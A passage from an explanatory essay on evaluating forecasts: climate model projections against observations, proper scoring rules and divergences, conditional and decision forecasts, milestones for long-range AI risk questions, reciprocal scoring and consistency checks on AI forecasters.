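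The best-known case is the projection that James Hansen of NASA presented to the US Senate in 1988. The scenario he considered most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54 per cent, but its forcing also rose 27 per cent faster than the real forcing. Correcting for this by dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an excess of about 21 per cent, within the margin of error. The correction fails for Hansen's lowest scenario, which held forcing roughly constant after 2000. Because the oceans respond slowly, temperatures keep rising for a while after forcing levels off, so the simple ratio makes the model look too sensitive. RealClimate's *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019), by one of the study's authors, acknowledges this problem and adds that the true forcing is itself uncertain, mainly because of airborne particles.

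Fourteen out of 17 is a good result, but the 17 projections are not independent tests. Three came from Hansen's 1988 model, the periods overlap, and all 17 concern the same planet. A short projection can also pass easily because its margin of error is wide. The average skill score was 0.69 against a baseline of no warming, which is easy to beat. That baseline was fairer in the early 1970s, when scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades.

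### What has happened since 2017

Hansen's middle scenario now looks closer to the observed warming. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026, gives an observed trend of 0.23 °C per decade since 1984, compared with 0.29 °C in that scenario. The scenario's trend is about 26 per cent too high before any correction for forcing, although the earlier figure of 54 per cent covered a different period.

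In a December 2025 post on Skeptical Science, *Comparing climate models with observations*, Hausfather compares the three latest generations of climate models with observed temperatures up to 2025.

| Models run around | Average model warming since 1970 | Observed warming in recent decades |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | About as observed | Above the models' range for trends starting after about 2003 |
| 2011 | About 10% faster than observed | Above the models' range over the past 18 years |
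| 2020 | About 23% faster than observed | Slightly above the models' average |

The middle column is a weaker test than it looks, because the models run in 2004 used actual greenhouse gas levels up to 2000 and their developers knew how much the world had warmed. Only the results for years after the runs are real forecasts, and for those years the two older generations of models projected warming that was too slow. Hausfather thinks it is too early to call this a failure. The world has warmed by about 0.4 °C per decade over the past 15 years, but that period began with a cool La Niña and ended soon after a warm El Niño, two phases of a natural cycle in the Pacific. He puts the human contribution at around 0.27 °C per decade.

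### Comparing one climate with another

Climate scientists can't wait thirty years to find out whether each new model works, so they also run it over the past, with the gases and volcanic eruptions that actually occurred. Erhardt, Czado and Thorarinsdottir (2017), in *Evaluation of time series models under non-stationarity*, explain why comparing such a run with thermometer readings day by day does not work. A run that starts in 1850 produces its own weather, so scientists don't expect its weather on 3 July 1995 to resemble the real weather that day.

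A day-by-day test can even favour a bad model. Suppose July temperatures vary around their average with a standard deviation of 4 °C. A model that reproduces this climate exactly, but whose daily variations are unrelated to the real ones, has an expected squared error of 4² + 4² = 32. A model that gives the average temperature every day, and so never produces a hot or cold day, has an expected squared error of only 16.

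The alternative is to compare the whole distribution of the model's July temperatures with the observed one. Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, extend the idea of a proper score to such comparisons. A divergence measures the distance between two distributions. It is proper if a modeller who knows the true distribution can expect the smallest distance by submitting it. They recommend the integrated quadratic distance:

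distance = ∫ (F(t) − G(t))² dt

F(t) is the share of the model's temperatures at or below t, and G(t) is the same share for the observed temperatures. With a single observation, the formula gives the CRPS.

Many researchers use distances that are not proper. *Ranking IPCC Models Using the Wasserstein Distance* (2020) uses one based on the effort needed to move one distribution onto the other. For a single quantity, its simplest form is the formula above with the absolute difference in place of the square. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues show what can go wrong with an example, which the table restates in degrees. In the example, the real temperature is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 30 °C, and there is one observation to compare with.

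| Expected distance (lower is better) | Model with the correct spread | Model that always gives 25 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance | 3.33 | 2.50 |
| Integrated quadratic distance | 1.67 | 2.50 |

The Wasserstein distance gives a better score to the model with no variation. In simulations, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues found that distributions narrower than the truth could still score best with as many as 25 observations. The problem disappears with enough data, but 25 observations of the hottest day of each year span 25 years.

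The ranking of climate models can also depend on which observations they are compared with. Thorarinsdottir's *Evaluation of CMIP5 and CMIP6 simulations of historical surface air temperature extremes* ranked the two latest generations of models. The newer models took more of the top places when compared with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, but the two generations did about equally well against another dataset.

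A warming climate also makes forecasts harder to judge, because temperatures from 1970 and 2020 do not come from the same distribution. Erhardt and colleagues compare models with observations in moving windows, short enough for the climate to be roughly constant within each. Any window length is a compromise, because a shorter window covers less climate change but contains fewer observations.

### Tuning and shared errors

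Climate models match past warming partly because modellers can see which settings of their formulas for clouds and other small processes reproduce it. Lewis (2023), a critic of mainstream estimates of future warming, makes this objection to a chart showing close agreement between models and observations from 1970 to 2020. The objection is fair for that chart, but it has much less force against projections from the 1970s, when modellers had little warming to tune their settings to.

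Another weakness of grading models by past warming is that the Earth has had only one past. In *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates of Future Warming*, Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026) re-examined how earlier studies had narrowed the range for the transient climate response. This is the warming reached when carbon dioxide, rising by 1 per cent a year, has doubled after about 70 years. The earlier studies plotted each model's past warming against its response, drew a line through the points, and read off the response that matched the observed warming. Their results excluded nearly all the fastest-warming models.

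But natural variability had held temperatures down in the years those studies used. A model could have had the right response and still looked too hot because the real Pacific was in a cool phase. Gyuleva and colleagues estimated and removed this effect, then added satellite measurements of the energy entering and leaving the planet. They got a range of 1.9 to 2.6 °C, compared with the IPCC's 1.2 to 2.4 °C. *The world is on track to warm 25% more than the official projections say* (Aris, 2026) reports their best estimate as 2.25 °C, compared with the IPCC's 1.8 °C. The article overstates the result by saying that the discarded models were right. The study concludes only that they have become harder to exclude, and Gyuleva told Aris that the result needs confirmation from other evidence.

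The new method also fails if all the models share an error in the quantity used to grade them, which is a real possibility. According to Eos, the measured imbalance between incoming and outgoing energy is now almost double what climate models predicted, a gap that comparing models with one another would never have revealed. The cause may be that the models mishandle sea-surface temperature patterns or airborne particles.

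### Is the spread of models a probability?

Several philosophers and statisticians have argued that if 90 per cent of climate models give between 2 and 4 °C of warming on some emissions path, it does not follow that the chance of warming in that range is 90 per cent.

Roman Frigg, Leonard Smith and two colleagues made the most technical case in 2014. They imagined a forecaster with unlimited computing power and an almost perfect equation for the number of fish in a pond. The forecaster runs the equation from many starting values and counts the results, as a weather service does. The equation's tiny error grows, and the forecaster soon gives high probabilities to the wrong numbers of fish. Running more starting values does not help, because every run uses the same faulty equation. The four used this argument against official projections from 2009 that gave probabilities for 25-kilometre squares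 of the United Kingdom as far ahead as the 2080s. They did not dispute that greenhouse gases warm the planet.

Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied that one equation's sensitivity to small errors does not show that climate models are sensitive in the same way. Projections describe averages over decades, which may be much less sensitive to such errors than the number of fish in a particular year. Their argument is stronger for global temperature than for rainfall in a single valley.

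Wendy Parker argues that agreement among models is good evidence only if the models would probably have disagreed had the conclusion been false. Models that share code and leave out the same processes might agree anyway. This objection does not depend on chaos. When the evidence doesn't support anything more precise, she argues for coarser statements, such as a range without a full probability curve. Joel Katzav goes further and would generally use models to show what could happen, without saying how likely it is.

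Someone building a sea wall needs more than a list of possibilities, because they have to decide how much to spend on each. If a probability is a degree of belief, an expert can give one that allows for faults in the models. In its 2013 report, the IPCC took the range covering 90 per cent of the models' late-century temperatures and called it "likely", which it defines as a chance of at least 66 per cent. The lower figure reflects a judgment about errors the models might share. It is more defensible than taking 90 per cent directly from the models, but nobody can check its calibration, because each range gets only one outcome and all the outcomes come from the same Earth.

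### Questions that begin with "if"

Event questions can also have conditions. Suppose a platform asks, "If the opposition wins the April election, will the two governments sign a ceasefire by December?" If the opposition loses, the platform voids the question. A prediction market then has to refund the traders, which is one reason Alexander gives for why conditional markets are scarce.

Voiding keeps a proper score proper. Let p be the chance that the opposition wins, q the chance of a ceasefire if it does, and f the forecast. The expected contribution to the forecaster's total Brier score is

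p × [q(1 − q) + (f − q)²]

which is lowest when f = q, as long as the forecast doesn't affect who wins. But the reward for care shrinks with p. If the opposition has a 5 per cent chance of winning, a forecast that is 20 points off adds only 0.002 to the expected score. A tournament with 200 questions of this kind would end up scoring about ten of them.

The larger problem is that only one branch can ever be scored. A forecaster might give a ceasefire a 60 per cent chance if the opposition wins and 20 per cent if it loses. The interesting claim is the 40-point gap, which no election can test because one of the two forecasts is always void. Climate scientists face the same problem with the emissions paths that governments did not take. They can partly get around this because physics relates warming to forcing, so a projection for one path is still informative about a nearby one. Political forecasters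 have no comparable way to adjust a forecast for an opposition victory when the opposition has narrowly lost.

### Why a conditional probability is not an effect

Even a perfect pair of conditional forecasts may not show whether a Democratic victory would harm the US economy, to use Alexander's example. Voters may choose the Democrats because the economy is already bad, and it may stay bad whoever wins.

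In an invented example, the winner of an election has no effect on the economy, and there is a 50 per cent chance of a recession before the election.

| | Chance that Democrats win | Chance of a bad economy next year, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|
| Recession before the election | 80% | 70% |
| No recession | 40% | 20% |

Suppose the chance of a bad economy is 53 per cent if the Democrats win and 33 per cent if they lose, and both figures are correct. A proper score would reward these forecasts, but a voter would be entirely wrong to read the 20-point gap as the effect of voting Democratic.

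One remedy is to make the condition more detailed. With a recession, the chance is 70 per cent under either party, and without one it is 20 per cent, so the gap between the parties disappears. Alexander notes that AI forecasters could do this for many background facts at once, which would be far too much work for a person. The answer will still be wrong if the list of facts omits one that affects both the vote and the economy. The method also requires an AI that is good at conditional questions, and about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary ones. The institute is studying the difference with replayed computer games, in which researchers can change one thing and observe the effect.

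### When forecasts make the choice

A government might use conditional forecasts to choose between actions. Suppose it will appoint whichever of two mediators is forecast to be more likely to produce a ceasefire. A forecaster believes the chance is 50 per cent with mediator A and 10 per cent with mediator B, and will get a Brier score only on the forecast for the mediator appointed.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Appointed | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
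|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | A | 0.25 |
| 5% | 10% | B | 0.09 |

The forecaster scores better by lying about A. The lie isn't penalized, because the government never appoints A and the forecast is void. The forecaster is then scored on an easier question, while the government is left with the worse mediator. This differs from the forecasts discussed earlier that influence an outcome directly, because here the forecaster chooses which question will be scored.

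Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm analysed this problem in 2010 for markets whose prices decide between options. Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues then showed what it takes to solve it: every option must have some chance of selection, however small. The organiser draws the option at random and divides the score by the probability of that draw. If a is the chance of appointing A, the expected score is

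a × (score for A ÷ a) + (1 − a) × (score for B ÷ (1 − a)) = score for A + score for B

Each mediator's chance of being appointed cancels out of the expected penalty, so the forecaster can no longer gain by steering the choice. An honest forecaster expects a penalty of 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34, while one who falsely says 5 per cent for A expects about 0.54. The government can still appoint the mediator with the better forecast 99 per cent of the time.

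The random draw also removes the problem of hidden causes. If chance decides who mediates, the state of the talks can't affect the choice, so the conditional probability reflects the effect of the appointment, as in a randomized medical trial.

In this example, appointing B one time in a hundred lowers the chance of a ceasefire by only 0.4 percentage points. But if the draw selects B and a ceasefire follows, an honest forecast of 10 per cent receives a penalty of 0.81 ÷ 0.01 = 81. The government must also keep its promise and appoint a mediator it considers worse. Randomising in this way may be tolerable for the design of a website, but it is hard to imagine for a decision to go to war.

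### Early milestones for distant questions

Some questions have a definite answer that will arrive too late to help anyone choose between forecasters. One substitute, as with rare events, is to score forecasts of the intermediate steps.

Suppose a forecaster gives some technology a 20 per cent chance of existing by 2060. She also gives a certain laboratory result a 25 per cent chance by 2028, and says she would raise her 2060 forecast to 50 per cent if it happens and lower it to 10 per cent if it does not. (These figures are consistent, since 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 10 = 20.) In 2028 we can score the 25 per cent forecast and check whether she revises her 2060 forecast as she said she would, but we still can't tell whether 50 and 10 were the right numbers. Another forecaster who gave the laboratory result the same 25 per cent chance but thought it irrelevant to the 2060 forecast would get the same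 score.

A milestone is therefore useful only if people who disagree about the distant question also disagree about the milestone, or at least agree on what it would imply. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people, most of them specialists, to find such milestones for the risks of advanced AI. It arranged the results in what it calls conditional trees.

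The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows that milestones may give little help in judging distant forecasts. In 2022, 169 people, 89 of them superforecasters and most of the rest specialists, forecast threats to humanity up to 2100. The median superforecaster gave human extinction by then a 1 per cent chance, and the median specialist 6 per cent. Participants also answered short-range questions, and in 2025 the institute published results for those that had resolved. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and people's accuracy had little relation to how high they had put the long-range risks. The results therefore gave no reason to prefer one camp's view of 2100.

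The milestones did show that both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the average chance they had assigned to AI doing as well as it did.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

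One mistaken view about the pace of AI would produce all four failures, so they are not independent. But the mistake has lasted. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 leading forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, which it then did. This is a good reason to doubt the same people's low estimates of what AI will do by 2100. It doesn't prove that AI is dangerous, since someone can be wrong about the speed of progress and right about its consequences.

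### Scoring against other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed in 2021, allows forecasts to be scored straight away. Each forecaster predicts the median answer of a separate group of skilled forecasters, and scores better the closer the prediction is. If the members of both groups expect the others to look for the truth, their best strategy is to look for it too. In a test on questions whose answers could be checked, people rewarded this way were about as accurate as people rewarded for accuracy.

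The method can catch carelessness, pet theories and arithmetic mistakes, because the other group is unlikely to share them, but not an error that everyone makes. For example, a forecaster in 2022 might have believed that the Olympiad gold medal had a 50 per cent chance.

| Forecast | Squared distance from a superforecaster median of 2.3% | Brier score after AI succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.23 | 0.25 |
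| 2.3% | 0 | 0.95 |

This treats the 2.3 per cent average as if it were the median. Reciprocal scoring would have penalised the better forecast and given the worse one a perfect score. To score well, a person with unusual knowledge has to leave it out, unless the others are likely to have it too. For questions about 2100, nobody will be able to use a later Brier score to find the mistake.

### Looking for contradictions

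A third approach is to check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other, which requires neither an outcome nor other people. If someone gives an event a 30 per cent chance by 2040 and a 25 per cent chance by 2050, at least one number is wrong, because anything that happens by 2040 has also happened by 2050. Suppose a contract pays a dollar if the event happens by a given date. A trader could sell the forecaster the 2040 contract for 30 cents and buy the 2050 contract from them for 25 cents. The trader would gain 5 cents whatever happens, and a further dollar if the event comes between the two dates.

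Other checks use the same principle. The chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100 per cent. The chance that two events both happen must equal the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. A forecaster's estimates are also suspicious if they keep drifting upwards on many unrelated questions, because a forecaster who can foresee a revision should already have made it.

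Such checks suit AI forecasters because a program can ask thousands of related questions without showing the model its earlier answers. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr applied them in 2023 and found many contradictions in the forecasts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Paleka and others later found that more consistent AI forecasters tended to have better Brier scores on questions that had resolved. Inconsistency is therefore a helpful warning sign, but the link between consistency and accuracy could weaken if developers trained models to pass the checks.

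A forecaster can be consistent and still be completely wrong. Someone who gives extinction by 2100 a 0.01 per cent chance and someone who gives it 50 per cent can both make all their other forecasts consistent with that estimate. Consistency checks can be used to rule out a set of forecasts, but not to decide between two consistent sets.

### What the long-range record shows

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, looked for evidence of how forecasts made decades ago had turned out and found little it could learn from. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others are precise, but the figures needed to check them are missing or inconsistent. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and researchers seldom had a simple baseline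 to compare the forecasts with, so a long list of correct predictions might consist of easy ones.

Philip Tetlock's work avoids most of these faults. Most of the Good Judgment Project's forecasts looked only one to six months ahead, so they don't help here, but in an earlier study Tetlock had asked experts about periods of up to 25 years. When he published the results in 2005, few of the ten-year forecasts had come due and none of the 25-year ones. Open Philanthropy points out that accuracy in that study fell towards chance over three to five years, but by less than people suggest when they cite it, as they often do, as evidence that experts do no better than chance after five years.

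In 2023, when more of the outcomes were known, Tetlock and colleagues returned to forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about whether countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whether borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast it better than other experts did. Specialists in borders had no such advantage on border changes, where accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead. So expertise can still improve forecasts 25 years ahead, at least on some subjects.

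This was a favourable test, since Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly. A forecaster who expects most countries to remain without nuclear weapons will usually be right. The result also depended on very few events. The specialists' lead grew when the researchers recalculated the scores as if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, but disappeared when they supposed that a nuclear war had taken place by then.
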